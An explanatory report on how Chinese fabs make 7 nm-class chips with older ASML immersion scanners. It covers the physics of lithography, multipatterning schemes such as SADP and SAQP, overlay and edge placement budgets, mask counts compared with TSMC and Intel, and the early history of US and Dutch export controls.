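# Making advanced chips with older lithography machines: how China upgrades and multipatterns its imported scanners under export controls

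## What does a lithography machine do, and which machines are in question?

Lithography is the step in chipmaking that puts a circuit's pattern onto a silicon wafer. A machine called a scanner does this with light. For the densest layers of current chips, the leading manufacturers use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The Dutch government has barred ASML from shipping them to China since 2019. Chinese chip factories, or fabs, rely instead on an older type, the immersion scanner, which uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light and holds a film of water between its lens and the wafer. They have several hundred of these machines, mostly from ASML, and use them to make chips in the class the industry calls 7 nm.

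Such chips are on general sale. When Huawei launched its Mate 90 phones in October 2026, the head of its consumer business, Richard Yu, said that advanced chipmaking in China still relies on DUV machines. He added that Huawei's phone chips compete with its Ascend AI processors for the same "very limited" capacity (AsiaOne, *Huawei unveils Mate 90 phones, leans on homegrown chip design*, 2026). Huawei does not disclose who makes the Mate 90's processor, but a teardown traced an earlier one, the Kirin 9030, to N+3, the third 7 nm-class process of the Chinese chipmaker SMIC (Lee, *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, 2026). Transistor density had improved again, but the chip was still well behind its foreign peers in efficiency.

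ASML has the whole EUV market and about 90 percent of immersion shipments, according to *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) by Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. Nikon of Japan is the other established maker of immersion scanners. The German company Zeiss makes ASML's optics, and Cymer, in California, makes light sources. ASML bought Cymer in 2013 and took a stake of nearly 25 percent in Zeiss's chip-optics subsidiary in 2016, according to Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?* SMIC is China's largest foundry, a manufacturer that makes chips to other companies' designs, and Huawei is its main customer for advanced chips. SMIC has licensed its N+3 process and the preceding one, N+2, to Hua Hong, another Chinese foundry, according to Huxiu's *SemiAnalysis公开麒麟9030拆解报告* (2026). Analysts usually measure SMIC's processes against those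 of TSMC of Taiwan, the world's largest foundry.

### How a fab prints one layer

ASML's *Lithography principles* explains that a scanner is a projector that shrinks its picture. Light passes through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern of one layer at four times its final size. The lens reduces the image and focuses it on the wafer, a silicon disc 300 mm across. One exposure covers a field of at most 26 by 33 mm. The machine then moves the wafer and prints the next copy. It is called a scanner because it lights only a narrow slit of each field at any moment and sweeps the mask and wafer past that slit together.

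Exposure alone leaves no circuit behind. ASML's *Strategic report*, from its annual report for 2025, lists the steps that make up a single layer:

1. The fab deposits a film of material on the wafer, for example a metal or an insulator.
2. It coats the film with photoresist, a light-sensitive layer.
3. The scanner projects the pattern onto the resist.
4. Baking and a developing liquid fix the pattern. The light has changed how easily the resist dissolves, so the developer washes part of it away and leaves a stencil.
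5. Reactive gases etch the film wherever the stencil is open.
6. For some layers the fab also fires ions into the wafer to tune its electrical properties.
7. It strips off the remaining resist and starts on the next layer.

Chipmakers build the transistors first, then the contacts to them, then many layers of metal wiring. Each layer must line up with the ones below it. Turning a bare wafer into finished chips can take six months.

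A modern 7 nm logic chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, by the American Enterprise Institute's count, but only a dozen or so layers are critical, meaning dense enough to strain the machine. Many of the others can be made on "dry" scanners, which have no water under the lens and use light of 193, 248 or 365 nm. The lack of EUV is therefore a problem for only a minority of layers. Chipmakers outside China also still rely on immersion scanners. Most patterning steps of a chip on TSMC's 3 nm process use them, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*, and ASML sold 131 of them in 2025.

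### What "7 nm" means

A node name such as "7 nm" refers to a generation of manufacturing process. Decades ago the number roughly matched the length of a transistor's gate, but now it is only a label. A more useful measure is pitch, the distance from one line to the next identical line in a repeating pattern. SemiAnalysis' *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions* gives the tightest metal pitch for three TSMC generations: 64 nm for the processes sold as 16 nm and 12 nm, 40 nm for 7 nm, and 28 nm for 5 nm. From 16 nm to 7 nm, the number in the name falls by more than half, but the pitch falls by only three eighths.

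Names also mean different things at different firms, and a single pitch can mislead as well. The tightest wires in SMIC's N+3 have a pitch of 32.5 nm, finer than in Intel's much newer 18A process. Yet *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A but lags 38%* (James, 2026) reports from a SemiAnalysis teardown that N+3 packs its transistors 38 percent less densely. Huxiu explains that Intel supplies power from the back of the wafer, which frees space on the front and allowed it to relax its wiring to 36 nm for a simpler process and better yield. Density depends on the spacing of the gates and the height of the standard circuit blocks as well as on the wires. N+3's density places it in the 7 nm generation, with 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre against 107.7 million for TSMC's N6, a late refinement of TSMC's 7 nm process.

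### The limit on a single exposure

How fine a pattern can one exposure print? The answer comes from a short formula, the Rayleigh criterion:

half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA

Half-pitch is the width of one line when lines and gaps are equally wide; ASML calls it the critical dimension, or resolution. λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. It equals the refractive index of whatever lies between the lens and the wafer, multiplied by the sine of half the cone's angle. Air has an index of 1, so NA cannot exceed 1 in air, and the best dry scanners reach 0.93. Water has an index of about 1.44 at this wavelength, which lets ASML's lenses reach 1.35. Water can't raise NA much further, because the sine is already about 0.94 and cannot exceed 1.

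The factor k₁ covers everything else in the process. ASML's *Rayleigh criterion equation* puts its physical limit at 0.25. Closely spaced lines on a mask split the light into separate beams, and the finer the pitch, the wider the angle between them. The lens has to collect at least two neighbouring beams, because one beam alone forms no pattern. In units of numerical aperture, neighbouring beams are λ/pitch apart, and the lens can collect two beams that are at most 2 × NA apart, one at each edge. The smallest possible pitch is therefore λ / (2 × NA), and half of that is 0.25 × λ / NA.

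To get near the limit, engineers shine the light onto the mask at an angle. In ASML's DUV machines, an array of 4,000 small mirrors shapes the beam for each pattern, and software distorts the mask in advance so that the pattern prints correctly, as ASML's *Pushing k1 further* describes.

For an immersion scanner, λ is 193 nm and NA is 1.35, so λ / NA is 143 nm. At the k₁ limit of 0.25, the half-pitch is 35.7 nm and the pitch is just under 72 nm. In production, the half-pitch is slightly larger. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di*, the product page for one of the scanners at issue, lists a half-pitch of 38 nm with light from two opposite directions, which suits lines that all run the same way, and 40 nm with light from four directions. These half-pitches correspond to k₁ of about 0.27 and 0.28, and to pitches of 76 and 80 nm.

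A standard EUV scanner has a λ of 13.5 nm and an NA of 0.33, so λ / NA is 41 nm and the smallest pitch is about 20 nm. Its wavelength is 14 times shorter than an immersion scanner's, but its optics gather light over a much narrower cone, so at equal k₁ it can print features 3.5 times smaller. ASML's newest EUV platform raises NA to 0.55, according to ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*.

The same formula gives the k₁ needed to print a chip's pitch in a single exposure. With an immersion scanner, the 40 nm pitch of TSMC's 7 nm process would need a k₁ of 0.14, and the 32.5 nm pitch of SMIC's N+3 would need 0.11, both far below the limit of 0.25. The 64 nm pitch of the older 16 nm generation would also fall below it, at 0.22. An EUV scanner could print the 28 nm pitch of TSMC's 5 nm process at a k₁ of 0.34, comfortably above the limit. A fab without EUV must make such layers with several exposures,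 or with added process steps that divide the pitch, which is called multipatterning.

### Why newer immersion scanners are better

Newer immersion models have not improved on the resolution of older ones. *ASML Ships TWINSCAN XT:1900i Lithography System for Volume Production* (2007) lists an NA of 1.35 and a resolution of 36.5 nm for the XT:1900i. Later machines have the same NA and a quoted resolution of 38 nm. With the wavelength fixed and water already in place, ASML could improve resolution almost no further, so it worked on overlay and throughput.

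Overlay is the error, in nanometres, in how the machine aligns one exposure with an earlier one. Suppose a fab wants lines 20 nm wide at a 40 nm pitch and prints them as two interleaved sets, each at an 80 nm pitch. If the second set lands 4.6 nm off, which was the overlay of the XT:1900i, each line has a gap of 15.4 nm on one side and 24.6 nm on the other. With an error of 1.6 nm, the gaps are 18.4 and 21.6 nm. Variation in line width makes the gaps more uneven, and wires that are too close can short and ruin the chip. Poor overlay therefore lowers yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. In a layer made with a single exposure, overlay error affects only how that layer lines up with the layers above and below.

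Manufacturers quote several overlay figures that are not interchangeable. Single-machine overlay applies when the same scanner makes both exposures with the wafer on the same table. Matched-machine overlay applies when a second scanner makes the later exposure, and it is always worse because no two lenses distort the image in exactly the same way. On-product overlay is the error on real wafers, which etching and deposition have warped between exposures.

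Throughput is the number of wafers a scanner exposes per hour, and a wafer is counted each time it passes under the lens. If a layer needs four exposures, a scanner rated at 275 wafers per hour completes that layer on only about 69. A precise machine is of little use in volume production if it is slow. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, gives the example of a Chinese electron-beam machine that officials in Hangzhou claim can draw lines 8 nm wide. It draws the pattern point by point, so it suits research and mask-making but is too slow for mass production.

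The gains in both quantities came from the parts around the lens. The NXT:1950i had faster wafer stages and a shorter measuring beam, which improved control of the stages' position by 50 percent, according to ASML (2008). ASML shipped the first NXT:1970Ci in the third quarter of 2013, according to ASML (2014). The NXT:1980Di followed two years later with new hardware and a finer calibration of the position grid, according to ASML (2015). ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2000i* describes a new sensor for reading the alignment marks on the wafer. The NXT:2050i has a stronger stage motor and a hood that loses less water and so causes fewer defects, according to ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2050i*. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2100i* describes a device that corrects lens distortion and a sensor that reads the marks in twelve colours, up from four.

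| Model | Year | Single-machine overlay (nm) | Matched-machine overlay (nm) | Wafers per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NXT:1950i | 2008 (announced) | 2.5 | not given | over 200 |
| NXT:1970Ci | 2013 | under 2 | not given | over 250 |
| NXT:1980Di | 2015 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 275 |
| NXT:1980Fi | in current range | not given | 2.5 | 330 |
| NXT:2000i | 2018 | 1.4 | not given | 275 |
| NXT:2050i | by 2021 | 1.0 | about 1.5 | 295 |
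| NXT:2100i | 2022 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 295 |

Most of these figures come from ASML. The single-machine overlay of the 2000i and 2050i and the speed of the 2000i come from Raaijmakers, who covered a talk by an ASML engineer for the Dutch trade magazine Bits&Chips in 2021. The speed of the 2100i comes from Tom's Hardware. The 1.5 nm for the 2050i is calculated from ASML's statement that the 2100i, at 1.3 nm, was 13 percent better. ASML did not specify which kind of overlay it meant for the two oldest models, but it probably meant single-machine overlay.

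The figures ASML gives at launch tend to be optimistic. Raaijmakers puts the NXT:1950i at 3 nm overlay and 175 wafers per hour, both worse than ASML had announced. The NXT:1980Di showed 1.2 nm at its launch, but the product page lists 1.6 nm or better. Scanners also don't sustain their hourly rate around the clock. The record for the NXT:2000i is 4,600 wafers in a day, about 70 percent of what it would process at a constant 275 per hour. The American Enterprise Institute's figure of up to 2.4 million passes a year for one machine equals 275 an hour without a pause. At the NXT:2000i's record daily pace, the total would be about 1.7 million.

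The 1980i family matters most for China. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that it made up most of the immersion machines Chinese firms bought in 2024, and export rules restrict it less than the 2000i and its successors. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi* markets the newest member, the 1980Fi, for "mid-critical" layers, those just above the most sensitive transistor layers. Single-machine overlay differs little between the two groups, at 1.6 nm for the 1980Di and 1.4 nm for the 2000i. The gap is wider when exposures move from one scanner to another, at 2.5 nm for the 1980Di and 1.3 nm for the 2100i. A fab can avoid part of that penalty by sending each wafer back to the same scanner for its critical exposures, but this gives it less flexibility when a machine is busy or down.

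Owners can also add many of the newer models' improvements to an older scanner, because the resolution is the same across the models and the improvements are largely in stages, sensors and software. A scanner's model number therefore doesn't fix its performance. In 2015 ASML offered to bring every NXT:1970Ci up to the performance of the 1980Di at the customer's site, and ASML's *DUV lithography systems* now advertises packages that upgrade any NXT scanner to the latest technology.

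## How do repeated exposures print features finer than the machine's limit?

An immersion scanner can print a pitch no finer than about 76 nm in one exposure, but the final pattern on the wafer can be finer. A fab can etch a first pattern into a hard film and then print a second one between its features. It can also print once and use a deposited film to multiply the lines. Chinese fabs use both methods, often on the same layer.

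### Splitting a layer between exposures

The simplest scheme is litho-etch-litho-etch, or LELE:

1. Software divides the layout between two masks, so that features too close to print together go on different masks.
2. The fab exposes the first mask, develops the resist and etches the pattern into a hard mask, a thin durable film above the layer it wants to pattern.
3. It strips the resist, coats the wafer again and exposes the second mask, aligned so that its features fall between those of the first.
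4. Another etch adds these features to the hard mask.
5. A last etch transfers the combined pattern into the layer below.

The first pattern must be etched into a solid film before the second exposure. Resist adds up all the light it receives, so two 80 nm gratings exposed half a pitch apart on the same coat would blur into a uniform exposure. Once the first pattern is etched into the film, the second exposure can't alter it.

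A fab can run three or four such cycles. The lithography analyst Fred Chen wrote on SemiWiki in 2023 that chipmakers no longer favour this for dividing the pitch of lines by more than two, because films can divide it without extra exposures. The film method suits holes less well, since they don't form neat parallel rows. Ai, Su and colleagues (*EPE contribution analysis method of multiple patterning lithography by Monte Carlo*, 2026) simulated a layer of vias, the vertical plugs that connect one level of a chip to the next, for a 7 nm process. The holes are mostly about 20 nm wide, with gaps of 42 nm or more. Any two holes less than 110 nm apart have to go on different masks, and the layer needs four. The scanner can't print a 20 nm hole even in isolation, so each cycle also deposits a film inside the hole to narrow it.

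In LELE, a constant shift between the two exposures leaves gaps of two sizes. Gabor and Felix (2019) explain in *Overlay error statistics for multiple-exposure patterning* that if the gaps become wires, the wires have two different widths, which worsens the timing of the chip's circuits, and that if the gaps become insulation, the narrow ones can break down.

Overlay error also depends on what the fab aligns each exposure to. Fabs often align both exposures to the layer below, because both have to meet that layer accurately. If the errors are independent, the error between the two exposures is √2 times that of a direct alignment. A later layer aligned to only one of the exposures has √3 times the direct error relative to the other. If the direct error is 2.5 nm, these errors are 3.5 and 4.3 nm. Gabor and Felix say the true figures are usually somewhat lower because the errors are partly correlated.

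### Dividing the pitch with a film

Self-aligned double patterning (SADP) needs only one exposure to form the lines. Raley, Mack and colleagues (2018), in *Benchmarking of EUV lithography line/space patterning versus immersion lithography multipatterning schemes*, went from a printed pitch of 80 nm to a final pitch of 40 nm:

1. The scanner prints lines at an 80 nm pitch.
2. An etch transfers them into a sacrificial material and leaves ridges called mandrels, which the fab trims to about a quarter of the printed pitch.
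3. Atomic layer deposition, which builds up a film one atomic layer at a time, coats the tops and sides of the mandrels evenly.
4. An etch that works straight downwards removes the film from all horizontal surfaces. Upright walls, the spacers, remain on both sides of each mandrel.
5. A different etch removes the mandrels and leaves the spacers standing, two for each printed line.
6. The fab etches through this stencil into the hard mask below.

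A spacer is as wide as the film is thick, so its width doesn't depend on how sharply the scanner can print. Each spacer's position is set by the mandrel it grew on, which is why the method is called self-aligned. In metal layers, the fab can fill the gaps between the spacers with copper, and the spacers then mark where the insulation goes.

Self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP) repeats the cycle. Raley and colleagues printed lines at a 120 nm pitch, grew spacers on them at a 60 nm pitch, and etched the spacer pattern into a second sacrificial layer. The resulting ridges served as new mandrels, and a second film left spacers at a 30 nm pitch. One exposure forms all the lines, and alignment is needed for the later masks that cut them. SemiAnalysis wrote in its article on the lithography restrictions that SAQP requires aligning four layers of lithography, which is a common misunderstanding.

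Errors in the mandrel's width or in either film's thickness change the final pattern. For a final pitch of 32.5 nm, with lines and gaps of 16.25 nm, the first mandrel has to be 48.75 nm wide and both films 16.25 nm thick. If the mandrel is 2 nm too wide, the gap at its centre grows to 18.25 nm and the gap between neighbouring groups shrinks to 14.25 nm. If the second film is 1 nm too thick, every line is 1 nm too wide and half of the gaps are 2 nm too narrow. Engineers call this uneven spacing pitch walking.

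### Two pitches from a Chinese chip

Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, measured pitches of 32.5 nm and 38 nm in the two lowest wiring layers of a chip made on SMIC's N+3 process. The Rayleigh criterion shows which scheme each layer needs. If a film divides the printed pitch by n, the scanner has to print n times the final pitch. Half of that is the half-pitch, and λ / NA is 143 nm for an immersion scanner, so

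k₁ = n × final pitch / 286 nm

| Final pitch (nm) | Scheme | Printed pitch (nm) | k₁ | Can the scanner print it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | single exposure | 38 | 0.13 | no |
| 38 | SADP | 76 | 0.27 | yes, at its rated limit |
| 32.5 | SADP | 65 | 0.23 | no, below 0.25 |
| 32.5 | SAQP | 130 | 0.45 | yes, easily |

The 38 nm layer is as fine as SADP can go in practice. The scanner has to print it at a 76 nm pitch, which is demanding but proven. WikiChip's *TSMC 7nm HD and HP Cells, 2nd Gen 7nm* lists five wiring layers that TSMC printed at this pitch in single exposures. Below 38 nm a fab has to move to SAQP, which makes the exposure easier because the scanner prints lines at a wider 130 nm pitch. The harder steps are then deposition and etching.

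SMIC doesn't publish its process, so Ahmad and Wagner infer the schemes from the finished structures. For the transistor fins, the thin silicon ridges that carry the current, they first considered a complicated pattern with two different mandrel spacings. They then compared the logic circuits with the memory cells on the same chip and found that one printed pitch of 128 nm, divided by four, explained both. The wires higher up have pitches of 80 nm or more, so they need only one exposure.

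### Cutting lines into circuits

Spacers can only make parallel lines. They also wrap around the end of each mandrel, joining two neighbouring lines in a long closed loop. A circuit needs separate wires of many lengths, so the fab exposes further masks. A cut mask opens the resist where an etch should remove a piece of line. A block mask covers the places where a wire should end, so that no trench is etched there.

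These masks account for most of the exposures in an SADP or SAQP layer. For one dense metal layer, Raley and colleagues count one immersion exposure for the SAQP lines and two for cuts. An EUV scanner prints the same layer, including the line ends, in one exposure. Two cut masks aren't enough if many wire ends lie close together. In *SMIC's SAQP + LELE Patterning Approach* (2026), published under the name chentfred, Chen analyzes a SMIC patent application and allows for up to four cut or block masks in addition to the mask that prints the mandrels.

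Line-and-cut patterning also restricts the designer. Mulkens, Hanna and colleagues compared EUV with multipatterning for ASML in *Overlay and edge placement control strategies for the 7nm node* (2015). They found that EUV lets wires turn corners within a layer, while multipatterning confines them to one direction. With multipatterning, a signal that has to turn therefore needs a via and a second layer.

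### Edge placement error

Edge placement error is the distance between an edge's intended and actual positions. Misalignment, wrong widths and rough edges contribute to it. Semiconductor Engineering's *Patterning Problems Pile Up* (2017) gives the rule of thumb that the total error should stay within a quarter of the pitch.

The quarter comes from the geometry of a single cut. At a 32.5 nm pitch, the cut has to remove the full 16.25 nm width of its line without touching the lines on either side. Each edge of the cut is safest in the middle of a gap, which makes the opening 32.5 nm wide. Each edge can then move by 8.1 nm, a quarter of the pitch, before the cut leaves a sliver of its own line or damages the next one.

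Mack and Adel (2023), in *Overlay and Edge Placement Error Metrology in the Era of Stochastics*, turned this geometry into a model. The distance by which the cut reaches past its line is

overshoot = (cut width − line width) / 2 − overlay error

Overlay counts in full because it moves the whole cut. An error in width counts by half because it is shared between two edges. If the errors are independent, their variances add up:

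σ²(edge) = ¼ × [σ²(cut width) + σ²(line width)] + σ²(overlay)

where σ is the standard deviation. Mack and Adel worked out the case of a 28 nm pitch, using error values they considered reasonable for an advanced process. The same values give this budget for one cut at 32.5 nm:

| Source of error | σ (nm) | Share of edge variance (nm²) |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the line | 0.92 | 0.21 |
| Width of the cut | 1.20 | 0.36 |
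| Overlay left after correction | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Local misplacement of the cut | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Local misplacement of the line | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| **Total** | **1.27** | **1.62** |

Limiting incomplete cuts to one in a million requires a margin of 4.75 standard deviations, or 6.1 nm. This leaves 2.1 nm of the original 8.1 nm for constant errors, such as a cut pattern that sits slightly to one side across the whole wafer. A large chip may have billions of cuts, and a limit of one failure in a billion requires six standard deviations, which leaves only 0.5 nm.

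Damage to the neighbouring line is the more likely failure, because variation in the mandrels and spacers also changes the width of the gap. With Mack and Adel's values for this variation, the standard deviation rises to 1.6 nm. Even at one failure in a million, the cut then needs 7.6 nm of the 8.1 nm margin on that side.

A 28 nm process tolerates much larger overlay errors. It prints its wires in a single exposure, so their pitch is roughly 80 nm or more, and a quarter of that is 20 nm. The same random errors would leave 14 nm for constant ones. An extra 1 nm of overlay error would use up 7 percent of that 14 nm, compared with about half of the 2.1 nm left at a 32.5 nm pitch. In the model, a constant 1 nm shift at the 32.5 nm pitch also raises the rate of incomplete cuts more than a hundredfold, from about one in 11 billion to one in 90 million. The exact rates are unreliable because they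 assume that errors follow a bell curve even in its far tails, but the rate does rise steeply with the shift.

AnandTech's *ASML Ships Twinscan NXT:2000i Scanner for 7nm and 5nm DUV* reports that ASML's target for on-product overlay in 5 nm processes was 2.4 nm, of which the scanner could account for 1.9 nm. Manufacturers normally quote overlay at three standard deviations, so 2.4 nm corresponds to the budget's standard deviation of 0.8 nm. Ai and colleagues assumed an overlay of 4 nm in their simulation of a 7 nm layer. At that value, the cut at 32.5 nm could tolerate a constant error of only 0.2 nm. Mack and Adel also assumed that an EUV scanner makes the cuts, and an immersion scanner would probably print such small openings less uniformly.

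Fabs can avoid much of this problem by making alternate lines from different materials, as Chen describes in his SemiWiki article. An etch that removes one material leaves the other intact, so a cut can overlap the neighbouring lines without damaging them. The nearest line it could damage is two pitches away. At a 32.5 nm pitch, the best opening becomes 65 nm wide and the margin at each edge grows from 8.1 to 24.4 nm. However, each set of lines needs its own cut mask, and the fab needs etches that remove one material with very little effect on the other.

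### How many masks and exposures?

A wafer normally passes under the scanner once for each mask, and spacer steps need no masks, so the number of masks roughly equals the number of exposures. Raley and colleagues reproduce a forecast by the consultancy IC Knowledge that lists the patterning scheme for each critical layer of a foundry's 7 nm process. WikiChip's design rules include the number of dense wiring layers at TSMC. These two sources allow a rough count of the masks, assuming two cut masks for the fins, two for each wiring layer, and one for the gates.

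| Critical layers | Scheme without EUV | Exposures without EUV | Exposures with EUV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fins (1) | SAQP and cuts | 3 | 3 |
| Gates (1) | SADP and cut | 2 | 2 |
| Contacts (1) | three litho-etch cycles | 3 | 1 |
| Dense wires (5) | SADP and cuts | 15 | 5 |
| Vias between them (4) | three litho-etch cycles | 12 | 4 |
| **Total (12)** | | **35** | **15** |

All 35 exposures in the first count use immersion scanners. The second count has ten EUV exposures and five immersion exposures. Tom's Hardware gives a figure similar to the first count, up to 34 patterning steps for 7 nm by multipatterning. SMIC's N+3 probably needs more than 35 exposures, because its finest wires are closer together than TSMC's and the cuts are harder to fit on two masks.

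Mask counts for the whole chip also include its many coarse layers. WikiChip's *TSMC Details 5 nm* measured the bars in a chart TSMC showed at a conference and scaled them so that the 16 nm process had about 60 masks. AnandTech's *Early TSMC 5nm Test Chip Yields 80%, HVM Coming in H1 2020* estimated the numbers from the same starting point.

| TSMC process | WikiChip | AnandTech |
|---|---|---|
| 16 nm | about 60 | about 60 |
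| 10 nm | 78 | 80–85 |
| 7 nm, immersion only | 87 | 90–95 |
| 5 nm, with EUV | 81 | 75–80 |
| 5 nm, if made without EUV | 115 | over 110 |

WikiChip estimated that N7+, TSMC's 7 nm process and its first with EUV, uses close to the 78 masks of the 10 nm process. In 2017 Semiconductor Engineering had reported a more hopeful expectation of 60 masks or fewer for 7 nm with EUV, instead of 80 to 85. The saving depends on how many layers a chipmaker moves to EUV, and TSMC began with only a few. At 5 nm it used EUV on more than ten layers, with each EUV mask replacing at least four immersion masks. Replacing four masks with one on eleven layers would save 33 masks, close to the difference of 34 between 115 and 81.

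### Why the other tools matter as much

The scanner largely determines the width of a line made in a single exposure, but in SADP and SAQP the width depends on the thickness of a film, and any error in that thickness carries through to the final pattern. The research centre imec specified that 7 nm wide fins made by SAQP should vary in width by no more than 0.5 nm at three standard deviations, according to Semiconductor Digest. Atomic layer deposition is therefore a key step, according to Bits&Chips' *China lines up multi patterning to bypass EUV*. The etch tools also have to remove the mandrel without thinning the spacers, and keep tall, narrow walls upright.

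SAQP can produce lines of uniform width when the tools work well. At a pitch of about 30 nm, Raley and colleagues found that SAQP lines varied less in width than lines an EUV scanner had printed directly. Both edges of a spacer follow the same mandrel wall, so they shift together and the width stays nearly constant. Four of the five researchers worked for Tokyo Electron, which sells deposition and etch equipment, but the physical explanation is sound. The comparison also dates from 2018, when EUV resists were less mature.

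Deposition and etching seem less important in a simulation by Ai and colleagues, where variation in the printed image, from focus and exposure dose, accounted for 82 percent of the variance in the size of the etched holes. Deposition and etching accounted for most of the rest. But the simulated layer used four litho-etch cycles, in which the scanner prints every hole, and the shares depend on the ranges chosen for each error. Keeping the contribution of deposition and etching within 2 nm still required controlling the film thickness to within about 1.2 nm and the angle of the etched walls to within 0.7 degrees.

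The third requirement is accurate measurement. In Mack and Adel's example at a 28 nm pitch, raising the standard deviation of overlay from 0.8 to 1.2 nm shrank the range of tolerable overlay errors from 3.5 to 0.5 nm. A fab that misjudges its errors by a few tenths of a nanometre will scrap or rework good wafers, or pass bad ones. Electron microscopes add noise to every edge they measure, which engineers have to subtract. Harry Levinson of the chipmaker GlobalFoundries told Semiconductor Engineering that verifying an improvement from 0.5 to 0.4 nm was itself a huge challenge.

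China therefore needs more than immersion scanners. As a fab replaces single exposures with spacer cycles, it needs more deposition, etch and process-control machines for each wafer. American companies have most of the market for those machines, according to SemiAnalysis.

### TSMC and Intel did it first

These methods were developed outside China. Memory makers were the first to use SAQP in volume production, and TSMC's N7 process made 7 nm logic chips with immersion scanners alone. TSMC's *2020 Annual Report* dates N7's volume production to April 2018, the year before the Dutch government blocked EUV shipments to China. By August 2020, N7 had produced more than a billion working chips for well over 100 products. TSMC added EUV in 2019 with a separate process, N7+, while N7 and its refinement N7P continued to use only immersion scanners.

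TSMC designed its 7 nm process conservatively. According to WikiChip, it chose design rules that let it print the wiring with double patterning, at a 40 nm pitch, and used SAQP only for the fins. Intel's 10 nm process, which has a comparable density and also did not use EUV, was more difficult. Bits&Chips reports that Intel had trouble when it tried to use SAQP in volume production.

SMIC's N+3 resembles Intel's attempt more than TSMC's because it uses SAQP for wiring as well as fins. The precedents show that immersion scanners can make good 7 nm chips by the million. They are less encouraging about SAQP wiring, which gave Intel trouble even with unrestricted access to the best deposition, etch and measurement tools.

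### How far could immersion go?

Resolution alone would allow much finer patterns. Dividing a printed pitch of 76 nm by four gives 19 nm, the limit that Chen gives for SAQP with an immersion scanner. That is fine enough for the metal pitches that Tom's Hardware's *Huawei patent reveals 3nm-class process technology plans* gives for the 5 nm class (30 to 32 nm) and the 3 nm class (21 to 24 nm). With SAQP, the 28 nm pitch that SemiAnalysis gives for TSMC's 5 nm process would need a k₁ of 0.39. Repeated spacers can produce even finer pitches. chentfred's *Variable Cell Height Track Pitch Scaling Beyond Lithography* describes schemes that divide the printed pitch by six or eight.

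Chinese companies and researchers have explored this route on paper. At a 2023 conference, a Shanghai group presented a design for a 5 nm process without EUV, with a metal pitch of about 30 nm and up to six masks on some layers. Chen estimated in *CSTIC 2023* that multipatterning alone would take around 80 masks. A patent from SiCarrier, a Shenzhen equipment maker that works closely with Huawei, describes a variant of SAQP that cuts the first spacers before depositing the second. In *SiCarrier's SAQP-Class Patterning Technique*, chentfred calculates that three masks could be enough for a layer at a 28 nm pitch, provided designers place all wire ends on a regular diagonal grid. SMIC filed a patent application in October 2024 for a method aimed at a 24 nm pitch. The method combines dense SAQP zones with looser LELE zones and uses some masks for both. Chen counts five masks in all.

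Chen's second argument for immersion is that chipmakers also have to split EUV layers between exposures at half-pitches below about 17 nm, where random variation in the light and the resist starts to cause defects. He therefore compares multipatterned immersion with multipatterned EUV and finds the difference smaller than most people assume. TSMC's figures, however, suggest a large difference at 5 nm, the generation that matters most here, where EUV removed about 34 masks, close to a third of the total.

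Edge placement is the tighter limit. With the error values in the budget above, a cut needs a margin of 6.1 nm to keep incomplete cuts to one in a million. An ordinary cut's margin is a quarter of the pitch, or 6 nm at a 24 nm pitch, so it would fail too often even with perfect average alignment. Cuts that rely on two materials would have a margin of 18 nm, and any immersion process at this pitch would depend on them. The Shanghai group's main worries were control of width and overlay. It named line cuts as the heaviest burden because its scheme didn't fully self-align them. Chen concedes in *Exploring Grid-Assisted Multipatterning Scenarios for 10A-14A Nodes* that keeping the number of masks down requires either more complex etching or tighter restrictions on where designers can place features.

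Experts disagree more about what chipmakers can do without EUV beyond 5 nm than about 5 nm itself. Chen reports that Burn Lin, a former TSMC executive who pioneered immersion lithography, has said SMIC can reach 5 nm without EUV if it accepts the high cost. According to SemiWiki, Dan Hutcheson of the teardown firm TechInsights agrees that SAQP may be enough for 5 nm-class chips but thinks EUV is essential for competing beyond that.

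According to Ahmad and Wagner, a successor to N+3 with the density of TSMC's 5 nm process would need shorter circuit blocks, and SMIC would have to shrink the pitch of the lowest wiring layer that connects one block to another from 40 to about 35 nm. That is below the 38 nm minimum for SADP, so SMIC would have to use SAQP for one more layer. The layer now at 38 nm would probably have to shrink to 36 nm and also need SAQP, unless SMIC relaxed it to 54 nm and gave up some freedom in routing. They consider each change plausible on its own, but expect the combination to be harder than the step from N+2 to N+3.

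## What did the export controls permit, and how many machines did China acquire?

Chinese chipmakers bought most of their immersion scanners openly from ASML while the United States and the Netherlands were tightening their export rules. Those rules blocked sales of the best models and sales to the most advanced fabs, but other Chinese buyers could still order slightly less precise scanners. In 2024, two years after the first broad US controls, 70 percent of the immersion scanners that ASML sold went to China.

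### From EUV to the best immersion scanners

The controls began with EUV machines in 2019. That year the US government pressed the Dutch to block the sale of one to China, and none has entered the country since, according to the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*.

In December 2020 the US Commerce Department put SMIC on its Entity List, which meant exporters needed a licence to send it US-controlled goods. The department presumed refusal only for equipment "uniquely required" for making chips at 10 nm and below, and decided other applications case by case. The US House Select Committee on the CCP obtained sales and licensing data from five large equipment makers. One of them applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC and its affiliates between 2021 and 2024. It received 110 and was refused 22, and the rest were pending or returned. Another received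 39 of the 66 it applied for. The committee thinks these licences very likely did not cover advanced equipment. But few machines are uniquely required for one generation of chips, and a fab can use the same immersion scanner for 28 nm and 7 nm.

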